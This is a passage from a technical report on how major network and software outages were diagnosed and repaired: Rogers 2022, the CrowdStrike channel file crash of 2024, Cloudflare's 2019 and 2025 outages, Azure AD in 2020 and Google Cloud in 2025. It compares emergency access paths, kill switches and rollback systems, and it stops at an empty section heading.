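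Finding the cause took about 14 hours. Engineers initially had no access to the error logs on the failed routers, and because Rogers had made more than one change that night, they had several possible causes to check. They first concentrated on the core routers, which had crashed, and overlooked the distribution routers, which had caused the crash. Some regions had service again by 8:32 pm, less than two hours after engineers identified the deleted filter, and subscribers in every region were reconnecting by 10:03 pm. Rogers limited how fast phones could reconnect, a precaution it had learned from a mobile outage in April 2021. Xona dates the end of the outage to 7:00 the next morning, about 26 hours after it began.

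Routers can also undo a bad change without any outside connection. An engineer sets a timer before making the change, and the router restores its previous settings unless the engineer confirms the change before time runs out. If the change cuts the engineer off, the router therefore undoes it automatically. Rogers had not configured this feature on its core or distribution routers. Xona leaves open whether it would have helped on the distribution routers. An engineer who confirmed the deletion in the two minutes before the core began to fail would have cancelled the timer.

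Rogers' *Response to RFIs* (2022), its answer to the CRTC's questions, lists recovery times for its radio stations that show how much a separate connection helped. All these stations lost the same core at the same moment. Three in Kitchener, Ontario, lost their programming at 4:45 am and were back 19 minutes later over another internet connection that was already in place. A station in London, Ontario, played stored recordings until 1:02 pm, when engineers managed to set up a similar connection. Two stations in Tillsonburg had no live programming until 10:58 pm. Reconnecting a radio studio is, however, much simpler than repairing a national network.

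### What Rogers promised and what it built

In July 2022, Rogers' chief executive, Tony Staffieri, promised to separate the mobile and internet networks and invest $10 billion over three years with a focus on reliability, according to MobileSyrup's *Rogers making progress on agreement for carriers to switch 911 calls* (2022). But according to Xona's later breakdown, Rogers allotted only $261 million of a planned $11.2 billion to the separation. Xona considers the total largely unrelated to the outage.

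The separate management network matters more for repair. Xona states that Rogers has built one that is physically and logically distinct, with its own core, distribution and access layers. Some locations also have out-of-band connections from other carriers to the routers' consoles, ports that let engineers control a router even when its normal network connections are down. Rogers has given competitors' SIM cards to everyone on its incident response and crisis teams. Xona judged these measures satisfactory.

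The evidence for the new network comes mainly from Rogers's written answers and meetings with its staff. Xona does not report watching anyone repair a router with the core switched off. The drills Rogers described after the outage were tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through a scenario, and Xona recommended going beyond them. It also noted that Rogers's drills before July 2022 had failed to reveal the missing backup links. Xona describes the status of automatic rollback inconsistently. In one passage it is implemented on the core routers, but a table of corrective actions lists it as still under investigation.

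Separating the mobile and wired cores has taken longer. MobileSyrup reported in 2022 that the work might take up to two years. On 4 July 2024, the CRTC's secretary general (Morin, 2024) required Rogers to report within a year on its progress and on whether its other measures were still effective. In December 2025, a CRTC director general (Baggley, 2025) wrote that the work on the core would continue into 2026 and asked for another report by 10 July, which Rogers filed on that date. The summary in CRTC's *General Information*, the regulator's public file on the outage, states that Rogers had fully implemented all of Xona's recommended measures by July 2025. This is the company's own claim, and the summary does not state that the core separation is finished.

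No general rule yet requires Canadian carriers to keep a separate management network. At the federal industry department's request, 12 companies signed a non-binding memorandum in September 2022 on helping one another during outages. Carriers must now notify the authorities of major outages and file reports afterwards. In September 2025 the CRTC opened a consultation on further measures, including backup access for managing networks, and asked which of them should be mandatory (CRTC, 2025). The consultation was still at the reply-comment stage in late July 2026, according to a CRTC staff letter (CRTC, *Telecom*, 2026).

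### How much the two cases can prove

It is well established that Rogers's repair depended on the broken network. Xona describes this dependence plainly, and Rogers had reason to play it down. Facebook's report establishes only that two access paths failed together. It is still unknown whether they shared fibre, a login service or something else, so the outage cannot be used to show that any particular design for out-of-band access is unsafe.

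It is hard to tell how much the dependence lengthened either outage. Rogers's engineers spent 14 hours looking for the cause with poor access, few working phones, no logs and several suspect changes. A separate management network would have given them the logs sooner, but they might still have suspected the wrong routers. Facebook did not report how much of its six-hour outage went to diagnosis, travel, getting through security and repair.

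The companies also shaped the record. Rogers decided which parts of its answers and of Xona's report to mark as confidential, and the published review has gaps where it discusses how the management network failed. According to CRTC's *Telecom* (2024), another staff letter, one participant formally asked for the blacked-out passages. Xona notes that Rogers had produced a full analysis of its April 2021 outage but none for this one. Rogers told the CRTC in 2022 that service began to return in the afternoon, but Xona's 14-hour figure puts the discovery of the cause at about 6:45 pm. Rogers also blamed differences between its two suppliers' routers. Xona denied that the routers were incompatible and blamed the missing safeguards. Xona, an outside reviewer with access to Rogers staff, could correct that point, but no such reviewer has examined Facebook's account.

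These two outages do not show how common the problem is. An operator whose emergency path works may fix a bad change in ten minutes and never publish a report, so the public record over-represents cases where that path failed.

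## Machines that could not receive the fix: the CrowdStrike update of 2024

On 19 July 2024, the American computer security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty file. Unlike the engineers at Facebook and Rogers, CrowdStrike's engineers still had the connections they needed to send a repair. The company withdrew the file 78 minutes later and had a good version ready for download, but many of the machines that had received the faulty file crashed before they could fetch the good one, and some stayed down for days.

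According to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), the file affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The effects were widespread despite that small share, because many banks, airlines and other large organisations use CrowdStrike.

### What was in Channel File 291

CrowdStrike's main product, the Falcon sensor, is a program that watches a computer for signs of attack. New versions of the program go first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. Between versions, CrowdStrike also sends small data files, called channel files, with patterns of suspicious behaviour for the sensor to look for, so that the company can respond to a new kind of attack without changing the program. Channel File 291 held patterns for the misuse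 of named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to each other.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the crash to a mismatch between the definition of these patterns and the sensor's code. The definition had 21 fields, each of which a pattern could compare with some fact about the pipe activity, but the code supplied only 20 facts. The first pattern, released on 5 March, and three more released in April did no harm because all four had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the sensor never looked for the missing fact. On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more patterns, one of which required a particular value in the 21st field. The next time Windows reported pipe activity, the sensor looked for a 21st item in a list of 20 and read memory beyond the end of the list.

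When an ordinary program makes an invalid read, Windows closes it and keeps running. But part of the Falcon sensor runs as a driver in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where the same error stops the whole machine. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) confirmed the diagnosis from crash reports. It also explains that security companies accept this risk because a kernel driver can see activity across the whole system, loads early enough to catch malware that starts before ordinary programs, and is harder for an attacker to switch off.

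CrowdStrike's several checks all missed the same error. Its automated tests used 12 cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st field. A program that inspects each channel file before release used the same 21-field definition, so it passed the file. CrowdStrike relied on the inspection program, a stress test from March and the four earlier releases, and did not run the new patterns on a real sensor before releasing them. Rogers had similarly relied on its earlier successes.

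### Why so many machines received it together

CrowdStrike rolled out new sensor versions in stages, but not channel files. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the faulty file was released at 04:09 UTC and withdrawn at 05:27 UTC. Any Windows machine online between those times with sensor version 7.11 or later could receive it. Staying one or two versions behind helped only customers whose version was older than 7.11, which had come out in February.

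The faulty update went out just after midnight in New York and in the early afternoon in Sydney. American office computers that were switched off for the night avoided the faulty file, because machines that came online after 05:27 UTC received the good one. Servers were more exposed because they usually run all night, and an organisation's servers often hold what its staff need to repair its other machines.

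### A race between the download and the crash

CrowdStrike published an alert three minutes after withdrawing the file. Its *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) shows that the company added workaround instructions at 06:30 UTC, two hours and 21 minutes after releasing the file.

By then the good file was available from CrowdStrike's servers, but only a running sensor could download it. The sensor saves its channel files to disk so that it can protect the computer without a connection. This is a form of the static stability that AWS recommends, but here it preserved the fault. After each crash the machine restarted, loaded the driver early in startup, read the same bad file from disk and crashed again at the next pipe activity.

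A machine could recover if it connected to the network and downloaded the corrected file before it crashed again. CrowdStrike advised customers to restart machines on a wired network, because a cable connects considerably faster than Wi-Fi. Stanford University told staff in *CrowdStrike Outage* that they might need several restarts, and that a machine that stayed online for more than 15 minutes had probably downloaded the fix. Business Insider reported that some of Microsoft's customers had restarted machines up to 15 times.

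Invented odds can illustrate why restarting repeatedly worked for some machines and not others. If a machine has a one in five chance of finishing the download on each restart, its chance of recovering within 15 restarts is 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or 96%. With a one in 20 chance, it is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. A laptop that joins the Wi-Fi only after its user signs in, and crashes before then, cannot recover by restarting.

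Two later measures made crashing machines more likely to recover. Microsoft worked with CrowdStrike to change the startup process of affected machines on Azure, its cloud computing service, so that they could finish downloading the fix. Customers had to request this change. On 23 July CrowdStrike added the bad file to the list of known threats that sensors consult online. It expected this to free some crashing machines with strong network connections, perhaps because checking a list is quicker than downloading a file. Both measures still required the machine to reach the network before it crashed.

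### Repair by hand

When restarting failed, somebody had to delete the file. In the University of Illinois' instructions, *HOWTO*, the user first lets the computer start and crash three times. Windows then opens its recovery environment, a small separate system with repair tools. The user goes through several menus to reach safe mode, in which Windows starts with only its essential drivers, so the sensor does not crash it. The user opens the CrowdStrike folder, deletes the file whose name begins with C-00000291, and restarts. The sensor works again and fetches the current version.

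The repair takes a few minutes for someone who knows how to do it. Few office workers do, and IT departments could not control crashed laptops over the internet. CrowdStrike made a video showing remote employees how to repair their own machines. People looking for instructions were also easy targets for criminals, and by 22 July CrowdStrike had found a fake recovery manual that installed data-stealing software.

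If half of the 8.5 million devices each needed 15 minutes of work by a person, the repairs would have taken about a million hours. The actual share is unknown because CrowdStrike's figures do not separate machines that recovered on their own from those that people repaired.

### Recovery keys on servers that had crashed

The menus often stopped at a request for a recovery key. BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows, protects the data on a stolen computer. Normally a security chip, the TPM, unlocks the disk automatically. If the computer starts in an unusual way, as this repair requires, BitLocker may require a 48-digit key that is different for every machine.

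Companies usually store these keys centrally. Many use Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's users and computers, which runs on servers called domain controllers. CrowdStrike's *BitLocker recovery in Microsoft environments using Active Directory and GPOs* (2024) shows how an administrator opens a management tool, finds the computer's entry and reads the key. This procedure normally takes seconds.

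On 19 July some domain controllers also received the bad file. Staff needed the recovery keys to repair the machines, but they could not read the keys without a working domain controller. At least one administrator wrote online during the outage that the keys were in a service nobody could log in to while Active Directory was down. According to the University of Adelaide's *University mobilises CrowdStrike solution* (2024), many administrators did not have access to their keys and could not recover their machines.

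An organisation in this position has to repair a domain controller first. If that server's disk is not encrypted, staff can delete the file and restore Active Directory, along with the recovery keys stored in it. If the disk is encrypted and its key exists only in Active Directory, they need a backup, a printed copy of the key or another domain controller that did not crash. Domain controllers in the same organisation hold copies of the same directory, so one working controller is enough. But if the organisation runs the same version of the same security product on all of them, as good security practice recommends, a fault in that product can crash them all.

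Directions on Microsoft (2024), an analyst firm, criticised Microsoft's tools for lacking built-in support for recovering machines with disks encrypted with BitLocker. It also warned that the next version of Windows 11 would turn on encryption for more computers, and that some of their owners would not know where their keys were.

### Ways to reach a machine that will not start

Microsoft assigned more than 5,000 support engineers to the recovery and released a tool that automated the deletion of the faulty file (Microsoft, 2024). The tool has two versions, which an administrator could put on a USB stick (Microsoft, 2024). The first starts the computer from a small copy of Windows on the stick and deletes the file, but it needs the recovery key if BitLocker is on. The second starts the computer in safe mode, where the user signs in with an account that has administrator rights on that computer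 and runs a repair script. It usually works without the key when the TPM alone unlocks the disk. Organisations often keep both the recovery keys and the passwords for those accounts in Active Directory.

A computer whose disk unlocks by itself can be repaired without the BitLocker recovery key, but the disk is also less well protected. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* describes training sessions, planned for August 2024, on bypassing this setup, including by intercepting signals between the processor and the TPM. Microsoft's method needed no such attack. Organisations that required a PIN as well as the TPM were better protected against theft, but they had to find either the PIN or the recovery key.

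Making the USB repair stick required a working Windows computer, and some companies block USB ports for security. For those cases Microsoft offered network boot, in which a crashed computer loads the repair system from another machine on the local network, so an administrator can repair many computers without carrying a stick to each one. The crashed computers need a wired connection and have to be on the same section of the network as the machine that sends the repair system, unless staff reconfigure the network. If network boot is off, someone has to turn it on at each computer.

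Hardware remote management comes closest to an out-of-band path. Many servers contain a second, small computer with its own network port, which runs whenever the server has power. Through it an engineer can see the server's screen, type as if at its keyboard, turn it off and on, and start it from a disk image stored elsewhere. None of this needs a running operating system, so it still works after a kernel driver has crashed the server. The engineer still has to delete the faulty file and may have to enter a recovery key. If the management port shares the ordinary network, or checks her password against Active Directory, she can lose access to it when the servers fail. Most office laptops lack this second computer, though some business models have one.

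Cloud customers could also repair a broken machine using a temporary one. *Recovery options for Azure Virtual Machines (VM) affected by CrowdStrike Falcon agent* (KaushalGhai, 2024) gives commands that create this rescue machine, attach a copy of the broken machine's disk to it, delete the file and return the repaired disk. The method works because the rescue machine reads the disk without starting from it. But it requires a working control plane and enough spare capacity for a second machine of the same size, and many customers needed both at once. The instructions say to try again later if capacity is short. One customer commented that the last command failed on machines the company had moved to Azure from its own premises.

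| Method | Someone at the machine? | BitLocker recovery key? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated restarts | Usually | No | A fast network connection |
| USB stick, direct repair | Yes | Yes, if the disk is encrypted | A working Windows computer to make the stick |
| USB stick, safe mode | Yes | Often not | An administrator account on that computer |
| Network boot | Often, to change settings | Depends on the repair chosen | A wired connection and a machine to send the repair system |
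| Hardware remote management | No | Depends on the repair chosen | A management network and logins that still work |
| Cloud rescue machine | No | Depends on how the disk is encrypted | A working cloud control plane and spare capacity |

### How long recovery took

CrowdStrike measured recovery by comparing the number of Windows sensors online with the number the week before. By its count, more than 97% were online on the afternoon of 24 July, Pacific time, and about 99% on the afternoon of 29 July. The 29 July count came nearly 11 days after the release, about 200 times the 78 minutes that CrowdStrike took to withdraw the file.

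These percentages make the recovery look faster than it was, because they cover all of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors, including those that never crashed. If the file had crashed half of them, a shortfall of 3% on 24 July would mean 6% of the crashed machines were still down. The count also varies by about 1% in a normal week, so the last few machines still down can't be distinguished from ordinary variation.

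Crash reports are also an incomplete measure. Thurrott's *Microsoft is Working with the Security Industry to Prevent Another CrowdStrike Outage* gives Microsoft's figures of over 4 million crashes on over 2 million machines that day, but Microsoft receives reports only from customers who agree to send them and whose machines stay up long enough to do so.

Preparation and improvisation made a large difference to individual organisations. At Grant Thornton Australia, an accounting firm, hundreds of PCs and over 100 servers crashed. TechSpot reports that engineer Rob Woltz remembered that a PC treats a barcode scanner as a keyboard while it is starting up. His team bought one to enter the long recovery keys, and the firm was running again within a few hours. This worked only because the firm could still look up its keys.

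Delta Air Lines took much longer to recover. It told investors that it had cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, at a cost of around $500 million, and its chief executive said that staff had reset 40,000 servers by hand. CrowdStrike and Microsoft replied that Delta had not taken up their offers of help, and Microsoft suggested that the airline had failed to modernise its systems. Delta denied this and sued CrowdStrike in October 2024. Delta's software for matching crews to flights also could not keep up with the backlog of changes, a problem that restarting the servers does not fix. The five days are therefore not a measure of how long the manual repairs took.

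### What CrowdStrike changed

CrowdStrike fixed the miscount and, on 25 July, added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of its list. It now tests every new pattern on a sensor before release. It also releases channel files in stages, waiting after each one to collect data, and lets customers choose when and where to accept them. Cloudflare made a similar change to its own configuration releases after its outages in 2025.

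Staging delays new protection, which channel files were meant to deliver quickly. It also only limits the number of crashes. If the first stage had covered 1% of the 8.5 million devices, the other 99% would have escaped, but 85,000 machines would still have needed a USB stick, a recovery key or a restart that happened to work, because withdrawing the file does not help a machine that has already crashed. Staff watching the first stage must also look for machines that stop reporting, since a crashed machine sends no error messages.

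Machines in the first stage could recover if the sensor counted failed starts and ignored its newest data file after several in a row, much as a router with a timer undoes a change that nobody confirms. But an attacker able to crash a computer repeatedly could use this feature to remove its latest protection.

A more thorough remedy is to move security software out of the kernel, so that a fault would crash one program and leave the computer running. CrowdStrike wrote in August 2024 that Windows still needed significant work before a strong security product could do without a kernel driver. Microsoft met security companies the following month, and its *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024) lists sharing safe release practices among the short-term steps they discussed.

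### Quick Machine Recovery

Microsoft's main remedy for computers that have already crashed is Quick Machine Recovery, a feature of Windows 11. After a computer fails to start several times, it opens the recovery environment, connects to the internet and searches Windows Update for a repair. According to the user guide *Use Quick Machine Recovery in Windows 11*, the computer applies any repair it finds and restarts. If that fails, it returns to the recovery environment and repeats the process.

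This would have ended the race in the CrowdStrike outage, because the recovery environment does not load the Falcon driver and the computer could have stayed online for as long as the download took. With this feature, the repair no longer depends on the ordinary copy of Windows.

Miller (2025), in *Windows Quick Machine Recovery Could Alleviate Future CrowdStrike-Style Outages*, points out that Quick Machine Recovery does not return a PC to an earlier state and can apply only a repair that Microsoft has published. CrowdStrike knew what was wrong within 78 minutes, but even with this feature, Microsoft would still have had to prepare and release a repair. Microsoft also announced that the first release of the feature would follow each computer's update settings, so a company that delays updates as a precaution may also delay the repair.

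The computer also needs a network connection that works from the recovery environment. According to Pureinfotech's *How to enable Quick Machine Recovery to fix boot problems*, a wired connection works best, and without a connection the feature falls back on the older Startup Repair, which looks for faults on the computer itself. Microsoft's *Windows recovery environment* notes that only test versions of Windows can reuse the Wi-Fi networks a computer already knows. Petri's *Ignite 2025* (2025) reports that Microsoft plans to support company Wi-Fi that identifies computers by digital certificates. Such networks usually check each computer against a login server, which could be one of the crashed machines.

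*Enable or Disable Quick Machine Recovery in Windows 11* states that the feature is on by default in the Home edition, and that Microsoft planned to turn it on for Pro computers that no IT department manages. The CrowdStrike file was least likely to reach these computers, because CrowdStrike's customers are mostly organisations with IT departments, which have to decide for themselves whether to turn the feature on. Miller's report, dated December 2025 and updated in April 2026, describes a tool for Windows 11 PCs. Domain controllers run Windows Server, so an organisation would still need another way to get back the recovery keys stored on them.

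The recovery environment can also break. On 14 October 2025 Microsoft released a routine security update for Windows 11 that stopped USB keyboards and mice from working in the recovery environment, but not in Windows itself. Anyone whose computer then failed to start could see the repair menus but, on most machines, could not choose anything from them. Microsoft released a correction through Windows Update on 20 October. Computers that still started normally could install it, but those already stuck in the recovery environment needed a touchscreen, an older type of keyboard or a recovery stick made earlier.

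## Kill switches and rollback systems that failed in use: Cloudflare, Azure and Google Cloud

In July 2019 Cloudflare's engineers spent five minutes getting to the kill switch that ended a worldwide outage. Once they used it, it took effect in two minutes. In December 2025 Cloudflare caused an outage by using a different kill switch on an internal test tool. The problem was access to the emergency control in 2019 and the control itself in 2025, but both times the servers could still receive a repair, unlike many of the machines that CrowdStrike's file had crashed.

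### A firewall rule in July 2019

Cloudflare's web application firewall checks requests to customers' websites against thousands of rules that describe known attacks. At 13:42 UTC on 2 July 2019, an engineer released a small change to these rules. One rule contained a search pattern that could take an enormous amount of computation to apply (Graham-Cumming, 2019, *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*).

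The troublesome part of the pattern looked for any text, then more text, an equals sign and more text after it. A server can divide a message between the first two parts in many ways, and when one division fails, it goes back and tries another. In a simplified version of the pattern, matching "x=x" takes 23 steps, and matching an x, an equals sign and 20 more x's takes 555. On real traffic, the rule kept every processor that handled web requests fully busy, and Cloudflare lost about 80% of its traffic.

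The engineer had released the rule in a "simulate" mode that blocks nothing, but the servers still had to apply the pattern to every request. Cloudflare's tests checked whether rules caught attacks but did not measure how much processor time they used. Some weeks earlier, engineers had mistakenly removed a limit on processor use. Firewall rules skipped the release stages that software passed through and went out on Quicksilver, Cloudflare's configuration system, which typically delivered a change to all of the company's machines worldwide within 2.3 seconds.

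Engineers at first suspected an attack and identified the firewall as the cause at 14:00. At 14:02 one proposed the "global terminate", a kill switch that turns off one component worldwide. To use it they had to sign in to an internal control panel through Access, Cloudflare's own login product, which was down. They reached other internal tools through a bypass that staff seldom used. They later discovered that some colleagues could not have signed in to the panel even if Access had been working, because a security feature cancels the credentials of people who rarely use it. An engineer ran the global terminate at 14:07, and traffic was back to normal by 14:09.

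The login trouble therefore accounts for at most five of the outage's 27 minutes. Finding the cause took 18.

The kill switch also left customers' websites without this firewall for 45 minutes while engineers tested a correction on a small part of the traffic in one city. An ordinary rollback would have kept the firewall running, but Cloudflare's rollback plan required two complete builds of the firewall, which took too long. Customers could do little during the outage because the dashboard where they change their settings ran behind the same failed network. Cloudflare promised to create an emergency way to move the dashboard off that network.

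### A bot file in November 2025

Six years later customers again could not get into the dashboard. The cause was the file that tells Cloudflare's bot classifier which traits of a request to consider. A database produces a new version of the file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to all its machines. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, reports that a change to the database's permissions at 11:05 UTC made it list many traits twice. The file more than doubled in size and exceeded a fixed limit of 200 traits in the proxy, the program that handles customers' traffic, which crashed the proxy's newer version. Many websites and services went down, including ChatGPT.

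Engineers took more than two hours to find the cause, partly because Cloudflare was updating the database in stages. Updated parts of the database produced bad files and the rest produced good ones, so for a while the whole network failed and recovered every few minutes. This looked like an attack, and the suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, happened to go down at the same time.

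Access also depended on the proxy, so most attempts to sign in through Access failed, though existing sessions kept working. At 13:05 engineers moved Access and a storage service to an earlier version of the proxy, which had the same fault but was less affected. By 13:37 they were confident that the bot file was the cause. They then stopped generating new files automatically, manually put an old one into the distribution queue and forced the proxy to restart. Most traffic was flowing by 14:30.

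Prince's list of remedies includes more global kill switches for individual features. This suggests that the engineers had no quick way to turn off the bot classifier by itself. Doing so would have left customers without bot scores but kept their sites running.

Customers could not log in to the dashboard between 11:30 and 13:10 that day because the login page needed services that had failed. They had trouble again from 14:40 to 15:30, after the repair, because everyone who had been waiting tried to log in at once. Cloudflare had promised in 2019 to create an emergency way to move the dashboard, but Prince does not mention it.

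Cloudflare's accounts differ on how long the outage lasted. Its later recovery plan gives about two hours and ten minutes, but the times in Prince's account show about three hours between the first errors and the return of most traffic. Some services did not recover until 17:06.

### A kill switch in December 2025

On 5 December 2025 Cloudflare was protecting its customers against a newly announced security hole in React, a popular tool for building websites. The firewall had to read larger requests, so engineers began raising the request size limit from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte in stages. Cloudflare (2025) reports that they then noticed an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size. Customers did not depend on the tool and nobody needed it that day, so the engineers turned it off with a kill switch. The command went through the global configuration system,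 which does not roll out changes in stages.

The fault that followed was in how the proxy handles one type of rule. Each rule has a filter, which selects requests, and an action, such as blocking or recording them. The "execute" action tells the server to go through a second list of rules. Cloudflare ran its test rules this way, so turning off the tool meant applying the kill switch to an execute rule.

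A clerk with a checklist could make the same mistake. He records every item in a logbook. When an item is marked "execute", he also works through a second checklist and attaches a blank slip to the logbook entry for its results. At the end of the day he fills in the slip for every entry marked "execute". One morning his manager tells him to skip the second checklist, so he attaches no slip, but the entry still has its "execute" mark. That evening he reaches the entry and looks for a slip that isn't there.

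The proxy had no instruction to skip a missing value and continue, so it stopped with an error and the visitor received an error page.

The kill switch made the servers skip the test rules, as designed, but the servers then failed at the step that collected the results. The bug had been in the code for many years. Cloudflare had used the switch successfully several times, and its staff followed the written procedure on 5 December, but nobody had ever applied the switch to an execute rule.

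The command reached the whole network within a minute of 08:47 UTC, and staff declared an incident at 08:50 after automatic alerts. They reversed the change at 09:11, and all traffic was back a minute later. The outage affected websites that account for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves. Two weeks later, Cloudflare admitted that its own security systems had kept staff from the tools they needed in both the November and December outages. Staff may therefore have spent some of the 21 minutes between the declaration and the reversal getting access, but the company has published no breakdown.

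In December, only customers on the older of Cloudflare's two proxy versions lost service. The newer version is written in Rust, a programming language that prevents this type of error, and it ignored the missing result. In November, the newer version had crashed while the older one kept running with wrong bot scores. Running both versions gave Cloudflare, by accident, some of the diversity that nuclear regulators require in reactor protection systems. Cloudflare will lose that diversity when it finishes moving customers to the newer version.

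In Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, still favours kill switches. He argues that complex systems will always misbehave in ways their designers did not expect, so operators need ways to change them while they run. But he also argues that every such control adds code that can fail in new ways. The obvious precaution is to test each switch on every kind of rule it might have to turn off, which Cloudflare had evidently not done.

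### Azure AD's damaged deployment records

A Microsoft rollback system failed for the same reason as the release it was supposed to undo. Azure Active Directory (Azure AD) was Microsoft's online login service, which many other companies used for their own applications. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft posts root cause analysis for this week's big Microsoft 365 login* (2020) reprints Microsoft's analysis of an outage that began at 21:25 UTC on 28 September 2020.

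Microsoft normally released changes to Azure AD over several days through five groups of machines, called rings. The first ring held no customer data, and the second served only Microsoft's own staff. On 28 September engineers sent an update meant for the first ring. A hidden defect made the deployment system misread its records of where updates should go, and it sent this one to every ring at once. The update crashed the login servers as they started. For most of the outage, only 17% of sign-in attempts succeeded in the Americas, compared with 81% in Europe. People who had already signed in were less likely to notice.

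Engineers found the cause and started the automatic rollback at 22:02. The rollback failed because the defect had also corrupted the records it relied on. At 22:47 they began changing the servers' configuration by hand, bypassing the deployment system, and finished at 23:59. Most customers could sign in normally by 00:23.

The failed rollback delayed recovery by at least the 45 minutes that passed before engineers turned to the manual method. The manual work took another 72 minutes. An automatic rollback might have been quicker, but Microsoft did not estimate by how much. Microsoft wrote in its summary that staff took steps to revert the change within minutes, but its timeline puts the attempt 37 minutes after the first failures.

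In this outage, one defect damaged the deployment records that staged release and automatic rollback both needed, which disabled both. Microsoft's manual method was the only one that did not depend on those records, and it worked.

Microsoft repaired the defect, gave the rollback system a way to restore an undamaged copy of its records, and ran wider and more frequent rollback drills. It also promised to speed up work on a backup login service, but that backup did not help during a related outage in March 2021. According to Microsoft's *Notification*, the backup could issue tokens, which prove that a user has signed in, but applications could not verify them because verification needed a service that the outage had taken down. Microsoft had also not yet finished adding its new protections to the deployment system. It expected that these protections would have prevented both outages.

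### A working switch at Google Cloud

Google's kill switch worked on 12 June 2025, but the outage still lasted hours. A policy with blank fields spread worldwide that morning and crashed Service Control, which checks whether each request to Google Cloud has permission and is within its quota. Ventrata, a Google Cloud customer, reproduces Google's incident report in full on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

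Google had added the faulty code on 29 May and released it region by region without finding the fault. The code included a kill switch, which Google calls a "red button", to turn off that part of the program. It had no setting for enabling the new feature gradually, and Google believes such a setting would have exposed the bug in testing.

Staff began investigating within two minutes of the first crashes and identified the cause within ten. The red button was ready after about 25 minutes and reached every region within 40.

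Smaller regions recovered first. In the largest regions, such as us-central1, many copies of Service Control restarted at once and overloaded the policy database, which each copy had to read as it started.

Suppose 1,000 copies restart in the same second and the database can handle 100 requests a second. Most requests fail and the copies retry together, so the database stays overloaded even after the original fault is gone. The usual remedy is randomised exponential backoff, in which each copy waits a random time before retrying and the maximum wait grows after every failure. If the 1,000 requests are spread over a minute, the database receives about 17 a second and can handle them all. Service Control had no backoff, so engineers had to limit how many copies could start and send some reads to other databases. Recovery in us-central1 took up to two hours and 40 minutes.

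According to Google (2025), the other regions had recovered by 12:48 Pacific time, about two hours after the start, and the main incident ended at 13:49. Products that relied on the affected systems took longer. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025), a copy of Google's updates, shows that the last to recover was a Vertex AI service that answers requests to AI models, at 18:18. Google published its first notice to customers nearly an hour late because the outage had also taken down the page for such notices.

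Google's switch had one narrow purpose and was supplied by the team that wrote the risky code. Cloudflare's was a general switch, which staff applied to a type of rule they had never used it on. A narrow switch is easier to test thoroughly, but an operator needs a great many of them. Google does not state whether anyone had tested its switch.

### How fast an emergency control should be

An emergency control is most useful if it acts everywhere at once, but both of Cloudflare's 2025 outages began with a change that took effect everywhere at once. After the 2019 outage, Graham-Cumming defended the speed of firewall rules because attackers often have a working attack soon after a security hole is announced. In May 2019, Cloudflare had used its fast channel to protect customers against a hole in Microsoft's SharePoint. The company decided to release ordinary rules in stages and keep instant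 worldwide release for active attacks.

By December 2025 Cloudflare had gone further, writing that near-instant changes are useful but "rarely necessary". The test tool that staff turned off on 5 December supports this, because leaving it on for another hour would have caused no problems. The bot file is a less clear case, since Prince calls it critical to send the file out often and quickly as attackers change their methods. Even so, delaying it a few minutes for checks would have done little harm compared with a three-hour outage.

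In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely blames simultaneous changes for several other large outages. Datadog, a monitoring company, lost $5 million in 2023 after all its machines ran an operating system update in the same period. But he thinks staging every configuration change makes sense only for very large services, because it takes months to build and slows every later release, and nobody notices the outages it prevents.

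Hochstein warns against reading much into Cloudflare's two outages coming less than three weeks apart. If 12 independent plane crashes fall at random over a year, the chance of exactly one in each month is about 1 in 19,000, so clusters are normal. He is right that the timing proves little about Cloudflare's general reliability. But the case against instant changes doesn't depend on the timing, because Cloudflare's reports show how the fast channel spread the fault in each outage.

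The times in these incident reports show how much of each outage a slower control would have affected.

| Outage | From first failure to the order that worked | From that order to recovery of most traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, July 2019 | 25 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Azure AD, September 2020 | 82 minutes | 96 minutes |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | About 25 minutes | About 1½ hours |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Nearly 3 hours | 6 minutes |
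| Cloudflare, December 2025 | 24 minutes | 1 minute |

Cloudflare's engineers spent almost all the repair time finding the cause and reaching the controls. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes a similar case, in which management of Azure's networking services began failing at 20:30 UTC on 30 September 2026. Engineers paused updates, moved traffic and tried to add capacity before they worked out that a recent change had slowed the control plane. They started the rollback at 01:15, and it resolved the failures within an hour. Except in the shortest outages, adding ten minutes of staged checks to any of these repairs would have affected recovery time much less than a quicker diagnosis.

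Whether those ten minutes are worth spending depends on how much is already broken. Suppose a fault has stopped a fraction f of all traffic, and releasing the kill switch in stages takes D minutes longer than releasing it at once. The delay then costs up to f × D minutes of total traffic. An instant release has some probability p of breaking everything for T minutes, which costs p × T on average. Staging is the better choice if

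p × T > f × D

In this example, T is 25 minutes, the length of the December outage, and D is ten minutes. If nothing is broken, as at Cloudflare before the 5 December outage, f is zero and staging is always better. If the fault has stopped 5% of traffic, staging is better only when the switch has more than a 2% chance of causing a general outage. If the fault has stopped all traffic, that chance would have to exceed 40%. The true threshold is higher still, because a bad switch can do little further harm to a network that is already down. Cloudflare has not published how often it uses its kill switches, so outsiders cannot estimate p, but it is surely higher the first time staff use a switch on something new.

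### Snapstone and the emergency lane

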